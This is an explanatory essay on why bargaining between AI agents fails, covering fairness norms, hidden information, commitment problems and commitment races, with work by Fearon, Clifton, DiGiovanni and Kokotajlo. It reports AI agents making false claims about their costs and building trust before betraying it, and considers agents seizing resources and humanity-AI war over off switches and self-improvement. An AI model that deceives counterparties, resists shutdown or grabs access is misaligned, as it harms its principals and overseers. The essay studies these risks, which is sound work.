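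The broadest data support the same conclusion, at least for simple disputes. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including a demand game in which two players each claim a share and the claims must fit within the total. In negotiation games between models, average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of what was at stake. Even two demands of 51% would exceed the total by only 2%, so most pairs should have little trouble making compatible claims.

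But an equal split of a pie is the obvious answer to a symmetric problem. We learn little from it about a choice between (4, 1) and (2, 2), which has several good answers. Affonso's tests of coordination under conflicting interests also used a symmetric game, the battle of the sexes, which has the same structure as the choice between (3, 2) and (2, 3).

Language models have often done badly even in the battle of the sexes. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same model play each other without communicating, each told that its counterpart was a copy. Several open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) beat the Nash equilibrium benchmark in most two-player games but did worse than it in the battle of the sexes. Two copies presumably have the same idea of fairness, but that doesn't settle which one should give way. Repetition seems to help, since all the models in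 *FAIRGAME* (2025) gradually coordinated better over the rounds. Communication helps less reliably. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), Llama 4 Maverick's coordination improved modestly over the rounds without communication and declined slightly with it.

Some of these failures may come from poor reasoning and have nothing to do with norms. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a gap between understanding an opponent and acting on that understanding. One remedy is to have the model predict the other player's move before it chooses its own. A new theory of fairness wouldn't help an agent that fails because it skips this step.

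*Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing norms directly. It used AI agents to repeat a classic experiment in which groups of five students had to agree unanimously on a principle for distributing income before they knew which income class each would land in. The options were to maximise the lowest income, the average income, the average with a guaranteed minimum, or the average with a cap on inequality. Of the 34 student groups, 23 chose the average with a guaranteed minimum, as did 29 of 33 groups of AI agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

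This apparent shared norm weakened when the researchers changed the models. Among groups built on Chinese models, 14 chose the highest minimum income and 15 chose the average with a guaranteed minimum. Among groups built on US models from outside Google, 4 chose the highest minimum and 21 chose the average with a guaranteed minimum. Groups also failed to agree more often when prompted in Spanish (15 of 34) than in English (4 of 34).

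These counts give a rough estimate of how often two groups that each reached an agreement would choose the same principle. The estimate is about 93 per cent for two Gemini groups and about 47 per cent for a Chinese-model group and a US-model group. But it is only 48 per cent for two Chinese-model groups, which drew on models from three developers. Country of origin may therefore matter less than whether agents share a developer. The samples are small, and the agents chose principles for a hypothetical society instead of bargaining over a real conflict between their principals.

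Later training and instructions can also make models diverge. Affonso found that cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, and that a model's developer was a better predictor of its rate than its size was. The rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent between generations of small OpenAI models, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. Cooperation isn't a standard for dividing gains, and more cooperative models didn't demand less in bargaining, but the figures show how far training can move models that started from similar text. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* also cites evidence that fine-tuning a negotiator to maximise its own reward destroys the balance between the two sides' outcomes. A principal with a strong interest in the result has a clear incentive to fine-tune its agent this way.

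It is thus reasonable to expect a common norm when two copies of one model split a sum of money, but unwise to rely on one when agents from different developers, with different instructions, face a lopsided choice.

### Reasoning together about principles

Agents that can't count on sharing a norm may be able to work one out. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to discuss the axioms behind the different bargaining solutions. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose a broader approach based on contractualism, the view in moral philosophy that good principles are those people can justify to one another. Agents would judge a proposed agreement both by what they gain from it and by whether each party could justify it to the others. They would also make commitments based on values, which specify how an agent will act in many situations that no contract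 lists.

The argument for this is that utility functions contain no reasons. They can record that one agent ranks Batch above Burst and the other ranks Burst above Batch, but they give the agents nothing to discuss. Agents can discuss a reason, because it can be wrong or turn out to apply to the other side as well.

The scheduling game shows how such a discussion might go. The institute's agent argues for Batch because it has the higher total. The retailer's agent replies that the total is meaningful only if both payoffs are in the same unit, and that tripling the retailer's numbers would give Burst the higher total, 8 to 7. But this objection also counts against the retailer's own egalitarian argument, which depends on comparing payoffs across the two sides. If both agents drop the rules that need a common unit, they still have the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Here both solutions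 select the fair coin, under which each side gives up something for reasons it can explain.

The two solutions won't always coincide. On the original cluster they give (5, 2.5) and (5.56, 2.22), so the agents would still disagree, though much less than before. An agent can also choose its axioms to get the result it wants.

Deck and colleagues found, somewhat encouragingly, that AI agents' individual rankings moved towards the group's choice during discussion more strongly than students' did. But no agent knew which income class it would be in, which removes most of the conflict of interest that makes bargaining hard. The agents might also agree quickly because they tend to go along with whatever the others say. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models negotiated cautiously and accepted most offers, while human players made concessions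 out of a sense of fairness.

An agent that changes its position in response to arguments is flexible, so it faces the same trade-off as the norm-adaptive algorithm. A rigid opponent can state a principle it doesn't hold, argue for it well, and never change its mind. Edelman and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask what procedure could stop agents from falsely claiming principles. One partial answer is for agents to listen to each other's reasons first, then apply Yudkowsky's acceptance rule to any remaining disagreement.

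If disagreement over norms is a major cause of conflict, bargaining failures should depend more on which agents are paired than on either agent alone. Two agents should fail to agree when they have no acceptable norm in common and the dispute is lopsided enough that their norms require incompatible actions, even if each does well against copies of itself and cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Failures should be more common between agents from different developers than between agents from the same one, and rare in symmetric disputes where both sides can observe the same coin flip. Pairs with at least one flexible agent should usually reach a deal, on terms that favour the more rigid side.

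## Hidden information and agreements that cannot be enforced

Even agents that share a standard of fairness can end up in a fight that hurts both. Political scientists have long studied the same problem in wars between states. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, observed that most explanations only give reasons why a state might find fighting attractive. But fighting harms both sides, so both could do better by agreeing in advance to a division that reflects their chances of winning. A good explanation has to show what stops them from reaching that agreement.

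### Why some settlement beats fighting

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 10. A can therefore expect 50 from fighting (0.6 × 100 − 10) and B 30 (0.4 × 100 − 10). Any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range, and its width is the total cost of fighting, here 20.

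In general, if A wins with probability p and the costs are c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. The argument assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided finely enough. If the parties dislike risk, the range gets wider.

This rules out some popular explanations for fighting. A's expected gain from fighting isn't enough to explain why A would fight, because A would gain more from a settlement of 55. The lack of an authority to punish aggression also isn't enough to explain why the parties would choose the more wasteful option.

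A disagreement about who would win can eliminate the range. If each side is certain that it would win all 100 but lose 20 in the fighting, each will insist on at least 80. But Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, and both could avoid the losses of a fight by sharing it.

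### Why an agent hides its costs

Now suppose B's cost of fighting is 10 with probability q and 35 otherwise, and only B knows which. A makes one final demand, which B can accept or fight over. In the table, B is assumed to accept when it is indifferent.

| A's demand | If B's cost is 10 | If B's cost is 35 | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | B accepts: A gets 70, B gets 30 | B accepts: A gets 70, B gets 30 | 70 |
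| 95 | B fights: A expects 50, B expects 30 | B accepts: A gets 95, B gets 5 | 95 − 45q |

A does better with the low offer, which leaves B only 5, when 95 − 45q is more than 70, which means q is below 5/9. Conflict then occurs with probability q. A knows that the low offer may cause a fight and takes the risk because the expected gain is worth it, so neither side has made a mistake.

The risk of conflict rises with q to almost 56 per cent, then drops to zero once A thinks a tough opponent is likely enough to justify making the safe demand. If fighting cost A 40 instead of 10, A would gamble only when q was below 1/3.

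A can't learn B's cost by asking. If the cost is 35, B gains 25 by persuading A that it is 10, so B will claim 10 whether its cost is 10 or 35, and A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves a general version of this. If B gives up nothing by making a statement and A doesn't choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces. In July 1914, Russian officials warned that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

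A costly signal is more convincing because a weak party might not be willing to send it. States send such signals by mobilising troops or staking their reputations, but these steps can make war more likely. In this example, a truly tough B also has little reason to send a costly signal, since it gets 30 whether or not A believes it.

The one-offer model probably overstates how often agents will fight. If B refused the demand for 95 and A could make another offer, A would rather ask for 70 than fight. Even if B had high costs, it could foresee this and refuse too. A can therefore gamble profitably only if B believes A's demand is final. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites theoretical results in which costly delay often leads to quick agreement, though hidden information still causes some waste.

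Disputes over rules have the same structure. Suppose the retailer's agent wants to limit long jobs on the cluster in the evening. The limit is worth 10 to the retailer, which can compensate the institute with night-time priority. Each unit of priority transferred lowers the retailer's payoff by 1 and raises the institute's by 1. The limit lowers the institute's payoff by either 2 or 6, and only the institute's agent knows which.

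If the retailer's agent offers 6 units, the institute accepts and the retailer nets 4. If it offers 2, the retailer nets 8 when the institute's cost is low and nothing otherwise. The low offer is better for the retailer on average when the chance of a high cost is below one half. If that chance is 40 per cent, two agents acting sensibly will fail to adopt the rule 40 per cent of the time, although adopting it would always have produced a joint gain of at least 4.

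Language-model agents can misstate their costs too. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a conversation between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller that contains a false claim about costs. The paper also reports that Sonnet sometimes tried to accept deals that would have lost it money, even though it always knew its own value or cost. This happened in 8 of 90 negotiations with the least information about the other side, 5 of 90 with coarse information, and none with full information. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent competing for a shared resource can misreport its need or priority.

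Honesty can therefore be a poor assumption when designing a negotiation. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) uses the best contracts that fully honest agents could reach, but only as an upper bound. It also simulates agents that keep their information private, start with an ambitious target, and lower it towards their fallback as the deadline approaches.

### Agreements that one side will later break

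Agents can also fight when neither is hiding anything. Suppose the prize of 100 is available this year and again next year, and the winner of a fight keeps it for both years. A would win a fight with probability 0.3 this year and 0.8 next year. Fighting still reduces each side's payoff by 10.

B can expect 130 from fighting now (0.7 × 200 − 10), and A can expect 50. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives B between 130 and 150 of the 200. But A can give B at most 100 this year. Next year, B could expect only 10 from a fight, so A will leave it only 10. B attacks now because peace is worth at most 110 to it.

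A would like to promise B 40 next year, but nothing would make A keep the promise. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not because it fears a later attack.

If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.55, B could expect 35 next year and 135 in total, so it would keep the peace. A would get 65 instead of the 50 it expects from war. A stronger party can therefore benefit from limiting its own growth, if it can show that it has done so.

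Longer disputes are more fragile. Fearon considers a prize that recurs forever, with each period's payoff worth δ times the previous one's and A's chance of winning rising once, from p₁ to p₂. B attacks first if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

Here c_B is measured in units of one period's prize. If δ is 0.9 and war costs B one period's prize, a rise from 0.30 to 0.35 is enough, because A can give up at most one period's prize before it becomes stronger and B's loss of bargaining power is permanent.

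A shift in power can also come from attacking first. Suppose fighting costs each side 10, and A wins 75 per cent of the time if it strikes first and 45 per cent if B does. A will attack unless it gets at least 65, and B will attack unless it gets at least 45, which leaves A no more than 55. No split satisfies both, although both would prefer many splits to a fight that they start at the same moment. At these costs, this happens whenever a side's chance of winning is more than 20 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is struck first.

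Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help, because the one who is shot can't retaliate. He doubts that such extreme cases are common between states and thinks first-strike advantages more often make other causes of war worse by narrowing the bargaining range. Such cases may be more common between software agents. If two agents can each revoke the other's access to a cluster, the one that acts first may win completely.

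Fearon includes an indivisible prize as a logically possible separate cause, but the parties can often get round it with payments, bundles or lotteries. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) presents a solution from the political scientist Robert Powell, in which the parties could run a trusted simulation of the war and give the whole prize to the simulated winner. In the first example, A would expect 60 instead of the 50 it expects from fighting, and B would expect 40 instead of 30.

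If A loses the simulation, it could still expect 50 from a real war, so it has reason to reopen the matter, just as the loser of a coin toss would. Indivisibility is therefore largely another commitment problem.

The same is true of a prize that makes its holder stronger. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The islands were easy to divide, but Stalin couldn't credibly promise not to demand more.

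In the cluster example, suppose the institute will double its own hardware next spring and will then need the retailer's cooperation much less. It can offer a generous scheduling rule today, but the retailer's agent has good reason to expect new demands in the spring. The retailer's agent might flood the queue now, while that can still hurt the institute. Some rules also change which agents can enforce other rules. An agent that gains access to everyone's logs, or the power to suspend jobs, will bargain from a stronger position next time.

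An agent's good record doesn't guarantee that it will keep an agreement either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes "last-mile betrayal", in which an agent builds trust over many small dealings and then breaks its word when the stakes are highest.

### Are there any other causes?

Clifton gives a longer list of causes in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of a 2022 series with Martin and DiGiovanni. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most kinds of human work. Clifton calls a conflict costly if all the agents involved would prefer some other outcome. Clifton assumes that each agent maximises its expected utility, and claims that the list of causes is then exhaustive. The examples in the table apply the list to the cluster.

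| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Private information that an agent can't or won't disclose | The retailer underestimates what an evening limit would cost the institute. |
| Inability to commit | The institute can't bind itself to keep a rule after it doubles its hardware. |
| An indivisible prize and no usable lottery | Only one agent can hold the administrator's key, and they have no coin that both trust. |
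| A poor equilibrium when a better one exists | Each agent floods the queue because it correctly expects the other to do so. |
| Miscoordination | Each agent locks in a demand because it wrongly expects the other to give way. |
| Fear of punishment for cooperating | One agent floods the queue because it suspects that the other attacks agents that hold back. |

The argument for completeness starts with agents that know everything relevant about each other. A theorem from 2010 shows that such agents can reach an efficient equilibrium if they can make conditional commitments and share a source of randomness. If every equilibrium is inefficient, the agents must therefore lack conditional commitment, shared randomness or full information, which accounts for the first three rows. If an efficient equilibrium exists but the outcome is still inefficient, the agents have either settled into a worse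 equilibrium or failed to predict each other's strategies.

This is a sensible way to divide the possibilities, but it is complete partly because the last three rows collect whatever the first three leave out. Those rows record that the agents missed a good equilibrium without fully explaining why.

The row on indivisible prizes is also doubtful. According to a footnote in the same post, rational agents who fight over such a prize aren't in a costly conflict. If no lottery is possible, there may be no available outcome that both prefer to fighting.

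The university lecture *The Causes of War* adds another mechanism, the costs of peace. Two states might have to pay for large armies every year to deter each other, and a war could be cheaper in the long run. This fits the taxonomy reasonably well because the underlying problem is commitment. The states wouldn't need the armies if they could commit not to attack.

A fight caused by differences in reasoning doesn't clearly belong in any row of the table. Two agents could see the same test results, interpret them differently, and each conclude that it would probably win. Neither would be hiding anything, and both would be maximising expected utility by their own estimates. Fearon excludes this case by requiring rational agents with the same information to agree, but Clifton's definition of rationality doesn't obviously require that.

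The taxonomy also treats each party as a single decision-maker. Fearon deliberately sets aside leaders who benefit from war while others suffer the losses. An AI agent could be in the same position if its principal suffers the losses from a fight. For these reasons, the taxonomy seems a good guide to what can go wrong between ideal agents, but not a complete account of conflict between deployed agents.

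### What AI agents could prove to each other

AI agents may be able to show a rival their thinking more directly than state leaders can, because the rival could inspect a copy of an agent's program. An agent too complicated to inspect could hand the negotiation to a simpler successor that both sides can audit, or the two sides could build a joint successor.

Sometimes the ability to prove private information is enough to prevent a fight. Suppose that when B's cost of fighting is 10, it can prove this, and A offers 31 to any opponent that does. A tough B accepts, because it expects only 30 from fighting. A can then conclude that a silent B has a cost of 35 and offer it 5, so neither type of B fights. Economists call this unravelling, because an agent that stays silent reveals what it is trying to hide.

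Disclosing private information doesn't always work, since proving one thing may reveal another. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing a territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 could invite inspectors to check its army, but they would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack.

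Suppose the territory is worth 100, each country loses 10 by going to war, and country 2 wins with probability 0.6 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. A longer version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, derives the threshold at which country 1 risks war by making a low offer. With these numbers, country 1 offers only 20 whenever it thinks country 2 is less than 60 per cent likely to be strong. A strong country 2 refuses and can expect 50 from the war, while country 1 can expect 30. If country 2 let the inspectors in, country 1 would offer 50 and then attack the weak point. If country 2 lost another 15 in that attack, it would end up with 35, so it keeps the inspectors out.

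Conditional disclosure solves this. Country 2 reveals everything only if country 1 has already committed to give a strong opponent 60 and not to exploit the weak point. If country 2 turns out to be strong, it gets 60 and country 1 gets 40, so each is 10 better off than in the war.

Di Giovanni and Clifton generalise the example. In their model, each agent submits a "device", a binding plan that reads the other agents' devices and then determines what to reveal and how to act. If the other devices are as expected, it reveals its agent's information and carries out the agreement. Otherwise, it punishes the agent that deviated and withholds its own agent's information from that agent.

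The result depends on several strong assumptions:

- Every device binds its agent, and the other devices can read it.
- An agent can prove its private information and can't prove anything false.
- All the agents start with the same probabilities for what the others might know.
- They share a random signal that they all trust.

Under these assumptions, a feasible outcome can be an equilibrium exactly when every agent, whatever its private information, expects at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it. Efficient outcomes that meet this condition are therefore achievable. Earlier results also required that no agent could gain by lying about its information, but verified disclosure removes this requirement. It would have ruled out the deal above, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong to get the 60.

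The theorem doesn't show that agents will choose an efficient equilibrium. Many wasteful outcomes satisfy the same condition, and agents with different norms may prefer different efficient outcomes.

The devices in the proof also recognise only one exact set of devices, so a harmless difference in code would trigger punishment. To avoid this, the paper builds on a simple program for the prisoner's dilemma. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and does the same. The unconditional cooperation stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. The paper's version applies this idea to revealing information and keeping an agreement.

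It still lets an agent gain a little by deviating, but at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2 per cent of that payoff when ε is 1 per cent.

Each agent must also stop the other from stealing information during the inspection. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of the agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's full code but can't act outside it. The copies report only what the devices permit, and the box deletes its contents if one of them tries to send anything more.

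*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes a similar use of trusted execution environments, protected areas of a computer chip that can prove what software they are running. An agent could examine another's secret inside one and be forced to forget it if the two don't reach a deal. The hardware is already practical for language models, but researchers have extracted secrets from such environments by watching the timing of operations and patterns of memory access. An agent might also keep a hidden copy elsewhere.

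### Why these methods may not be enough

Clifton gives three reasons why even very capable AI systems might not use these methods. The first is competitive pressure. Designing a more transparent successor takes time, and an agent that stops to do it may fall behind a rival that doesn't. This problem would be worst early on, when several AI systems are gaining power quickly.

Early systems might also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves. Being at human level on average wouldn't help much if they acquired the dangerous abilities first.

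Finally, some information may be too complicated to disclose. An agent's willingness to fight might depend on its whole program, so the only way to discover it would be to simulate many possible disputes, which takes a lot of computing power. In 2023, Di Giovanni and Clifton wrote that no existing AI system had the transparency and commitment ability that their model requires. A neural network's commitments may be spread across billions of numbers, and agents from different developers may not be able to read each other's commitments.

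Their program also illustrates the computational problem. It is certain to stop only after two consecutive random draws fall below ε. If ε is 10 per cent, that takes about 110 levels of simulation on average, and each level can double the number of program calls. Raising ε shortens the process but lets a cheater gain more, and at 10 per cent the gain could already be up to 23 per cent of the highest payoff. Agents used in practice would need a shortcut, such as storing and reusing earlier results.

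Understanding an agent's code perfectly may not be enough, because the agent must also show that this code controls its behaviour. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical and that different agents may have incompatible ways of committing.

Partial progress could make conflict worse. Clifton warns that agents better at making commitments may make more threats, and that two agents may commit to incompatible demands. It therefore seems safer to improve agents' ability to prove private information before their ability to make commitments, especially if they can reveal what they stand to lose without exposing a weakness.

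### Agents that don't mind fighting

So far, the agents have cared only about their own payoffs, but a spiteful agent also values the other side's losses. Suppose A and B dispute the original prize of 100, with a known cost of 10 each, but each now subtracts a fraction s of the other's payoff from its own.

If only A is spiteful and s is 0.5, the least A will accept rises from 50 to about 57. If both agents are equally spiteful, the bargaining range shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. When s reaches 1, the only split both will accept is 60:40, because each agent then cares only about the difference between the two payoffs.

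Spite also makes gambling more attractive when information is hidden. In the earlier example with a final offer, an A with s = 1 would make the low offer whenever q was below 5/7, instead of 5/9, so the likelihood of conflict could reach 71 per cent.

An unforgiving agent would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. If A insists on 65 and B refuses to let A have more than 60, they will fight even though both demands fall within the original range. They behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to.

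Clifton considers the pure forms of spite and unforgivingness unlikely, but milder versions could make every other cause of conflict more dangerous. Training could produce them by accident. If developers keep the agents that score highest relative to their opponents, an agent can benefit from giving up 5 points to make its opponent lose 10. An agent that learns from human behaviour might also copy biases that people would reject on reflection. Developers can reduce these risks by changing the training environment or by searching for such preferences before deployment.

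### A comparison with war between humans and AI

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to a possible war between humanity and AI systems with roughly human-level power and conflicting goals. He argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong in this case. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of who would win a war, and no such war has taken place. AI systems may also be hard to interpret and behave unpredictably in new situations.

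This uncertainty wouldn't cause a war by itself, because two sides that found the outcome equally hard to predict could still agree on the odds. Goldstein adds that humans and AI systems may analyse evidence differently, that people may be overconfident, and that both sides have an incentive to bluff. Only the incentive to bluff fits Fearon's strict account of rational conflict. The other two depend on the differences in reasoning that Clifton's taxonomy handles poorly, but they may well matter more in practice.

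Goldstein's argument about commitment is stronger. AI systems can improve quickly, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may eventually improve themselves, so humanity might doubt that a deal would survive the next jump. Some of the most important deals would also shift power directly. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI system, and getting permission to improve itself would strengthen it. He proposes limits on capability growth, which would work like A's decision to hold its chance of victory at 0.55.

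He also worries about how a war would escalate. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies can rely on familiar limits, such as sparing each other's cities and civilians, but an AI system may have no cities or civilians.

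Two AI agents would probably have more in common with each other. Both might depend on computing power and access keys, so they could agree not to interfere with each other's and to respond in kind to a violation. They could also let each other inspect copies of themselves, which no human government can do. But a new model or a larger budget could still change their power overnight, and better disclosure would not help with that unless the agents could also bind their future selves to the agreement.

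If these are the causes, bargaining should fail more often when agents make final offers without knowing the other side's costs, and less often when agents can verify those costs. Unsupported claims about costs should make little difference. These predictions are about how often bargaining fails, because an agent that makes the same reasonable gamble ten times may cause a fight only four times. *War Is in the Error Term* similarly argues that explaining an individual war is like explaining why a coin landed heads.

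When agents cannot commit to keeping an agreement, we should expect conflict to cluster when one agent anticipates a large and lasting gain in power soon, and we should expect the agent about to lose power to start it in most cases. Small, gradual changes should cause less conflict, as should gains that the stronger agent can verifiably limit. Rules that give one side control over enforcement should be harder to agree on than rules that only divide time or resources. Agents trained to beat their opponents should fail to settle more often than agents trained to maximise their own payoffs, even with the same information and options.

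## Commitments that turn out to be incompatible

An agent that can't make binding commitments may end up in a fight because nobody believes its promises, but the ability to make them can also cause fights, even between agents that have no secrets from each other.

Suppose two agents must divide a prize of 100, and each can simultaneously commit to a demand that it can never lower. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded. Otherwise, both get nothing. Each agent knows exactly what the prize is worth to the other and how damaging a fight would be, but not what the other will demand. It expects a demand of 40 with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.3.

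| Own demand | Payoff if the other demands 40 | Payoff if the other demands 60 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 35 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 42 |

Both agents demand 60, so both get nothing. Demanding an equal split of 50 looks less attractive to them than demanding 60, because it also clashes with a demand of 60 and earns less against a demand of 40.

Each agent calculated correctly but was wrong about the other. An agent does better on average by demanding 60 than by demanding 40 whenever the chance that the other will demand 40 is above two thirds. Had both agents put that chance at 65 per cent instead of 70, both would have demanded 40 and left only 20 unclaimed. If 40 and 60 were the only possible demands, each agent would demand 60 one third of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, and they would clash one time in nine.

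Anthony DiGiovanni, a co-author of the work on conditional disclosure, stresses in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that a gamble like this can be sensible beforehand even if both sides regret the result. Whether it is sensible also depends on how much the agents lose in a clash. If each lost 30 in addition to the prize, demanding 60 would be worth only 33, and both would ask for 40.

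Clifton lists incompatible commitments as a cause of conflict, under the name "miscoordination". Better disclosure isn't enough to prevent them, because although an agent can prove how much it would lose in a fight, it can't prove what it will demand until it has decided.

### Racing to commit first

One remedy is for one agent to commit first. If it locks in 60 and the other sees this in time, the other's best reply is to demand 40. But the first agent could just as well lock in 99, since the other would still rather have 1 than nothing. Each agent therefore wants to commit first.

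In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described how agents can make incompatible commitments. His standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because only the other can still swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

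Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent makes a threat whenever it expects the victim to give in and not retaliate. It also gives in to credible threats, because the threatener's past conduct has no bearing on what is best now. He calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards". Concern for reputation restrains them when the stakes are low, since giving in once invites more threats. It may not be enough when a single dispute decides almost everything.

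In this argument, whether an agent moves "first" depends on how much it had learned about the other agent when it made its choice, not on when it chose. An agent that locks in a demand on Tuesday without looking at what the other locked in on Monday is as free of the other's influence as if it had chosen before it.

The race to commit first can also make agents commit before they have thought enough. Both would be better off if they first learned more about the world and each other, but each gains by committing slightly sooner than the other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other regards any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as bullying. When they meet years later, they end up in an all-out war.

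In the shared cluster example, a small difference is enough to make the agents' commitments incompatible. Suppose the institute's agent claims its Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff of 5.56, which requires 5.56 blocks of time, and the retailer's agent claims its Nash payoff of 2.5, which requires 5 blocks. The claims add up to 10.56 blocks, but the day has only ten. Each agent sees the other's claim as bullying, and both get 0 because of a disagreement over about half a block. If the two standards were swapped, the claims would add up to 9.44 blocks, and both could be met.

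Kokotajlo called these claims "vaguely stated and weakly held" when he published them, though in 2020 he added that he considered the problem one of the most important to think about.

### Programs that read each other

A steering wheel thrown out of a car is a crude commitment because it can't respond to anything, whereas a program can respond to what the other player has committed to. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code before it acts. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) recounts later work showing that reading each other's code makes cooperation possible in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

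Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. A classic program, which DiGiovanni credits to McAfee, cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. However, the program defects even if the other program's code differs only trivially from its own. The program described earlier, which simulates its opponent, avoids this.

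Programs that cooperate only with an intended partner can solve the prisoner's dilemma, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to get there. They don't settle a bargaining problem, where the agents prefer different agreements. When two agents divide 100, one pair of programs can enforce a 50:50 split if each program accepts the split only when the other is its intended partner. Another pair can enforce 60:40 in the same way. Both pairs are program equilibria. But if one agent submits its half of the 60:40 pair and the other submits its half of the 50:50 pair, the programs don't match and both agents get nothing. The agents still have to agree on which pair to use, which is the same dispute over how to divide the 100.

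### DiGiovanni's model

Program equilibrium assumes that both players submit finished programs at the same time. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) also uses programs but lets the agents build up their commitments over time.

Suppose two AI agents, A and B, dispute 100 units of computing time. The model also applies to the other disputes listed earlier, and to what an AI system should receive for promising not to sabotage safety work. It divides the dispute into the periods before and after T, the moment when each agent first knows the single program that the other has committed to. T depends on when the agents choose their programs and how long they take to verify them, not on a deadline that someone imposes.

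After T, the programs bargain. Each reports its demand and what its agent will do if the talks fail, such as leave the computing time alone or start a conflict. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the time accordingly. If they are incompatible, as when A locks in 50 and B locks in 70, each agent does what its program said it would do if the talks failed.

A program can base its demands on how the other program would respond. In DiGiovanni's simplified example, A's program demands everything if it can prove that B's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it insists on at least half, and fights if B refuses. A therefore has more options than making one rigid demand or giving in to whoever committed first.

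Before T, each agent can do three kinds of thing, in any order and more than once.

- It can commit to some limit on the program it will use, and try to make that limit verifiable. News of the commitment may take time to arrive.
- It can open or close an information channel, such as a server that both agents trust, through which it would learn about the other's commitments.
- It can prepare, for instance by thinking about strategy or by developing better ways of making and checking commitments.

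A commitment at this stage can be partial. Agent A might promise never to accept less than 50 but leave open whether it will ask for 50 or 70. It might also delegate the remaining decisions to a successor, bind itself to one method of making decisions, or adopt rules of impartial bargaining that outsiders can audit. This lets A secure some influence early but wait to choose a full program until it knows more.

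Closing a channel can also be useful. Suppose A wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that it will. In the meantime, B might commit to a high demand, hoping that A will see it and give way. If A shows that it has closed its channel, B knows the demand can't influence A and has less reason to make it. But B may close its own channel for the same reason, and then neither agent will know what the other has committed to.

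In the model, all commitments are fully credible, neither agent has private information of the kind that Fearon studied, and only two agents interact at a time, so reputation has no explicit role. The model also omits the choices of the people who build the agents. These simplifications help isolate one cause of conflict, but they make the model a poor guide to how often conflict would occur.

### Why an agent might refuse to look

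The agents can inspect each other's programs, so B could seemingly avoid any clash by reading A's program before choosing its own. DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"*, a follow-up to the model, explains why B might choose not to read it first.

A's program can respond to whether B looked. If B did, it probably meant to adapt to A's demand and is likely to give in, so A has a reason to ask for more. If A asks for 70 in that case, B is sure to get 30 by looking. If B instead locks in a demand of 50 without looking, it gets 50, or nothing if A demands more than half from a B that didn't look. B does better on average by not looking if it thinks the chance of A making such a demand is below 40 per cent.

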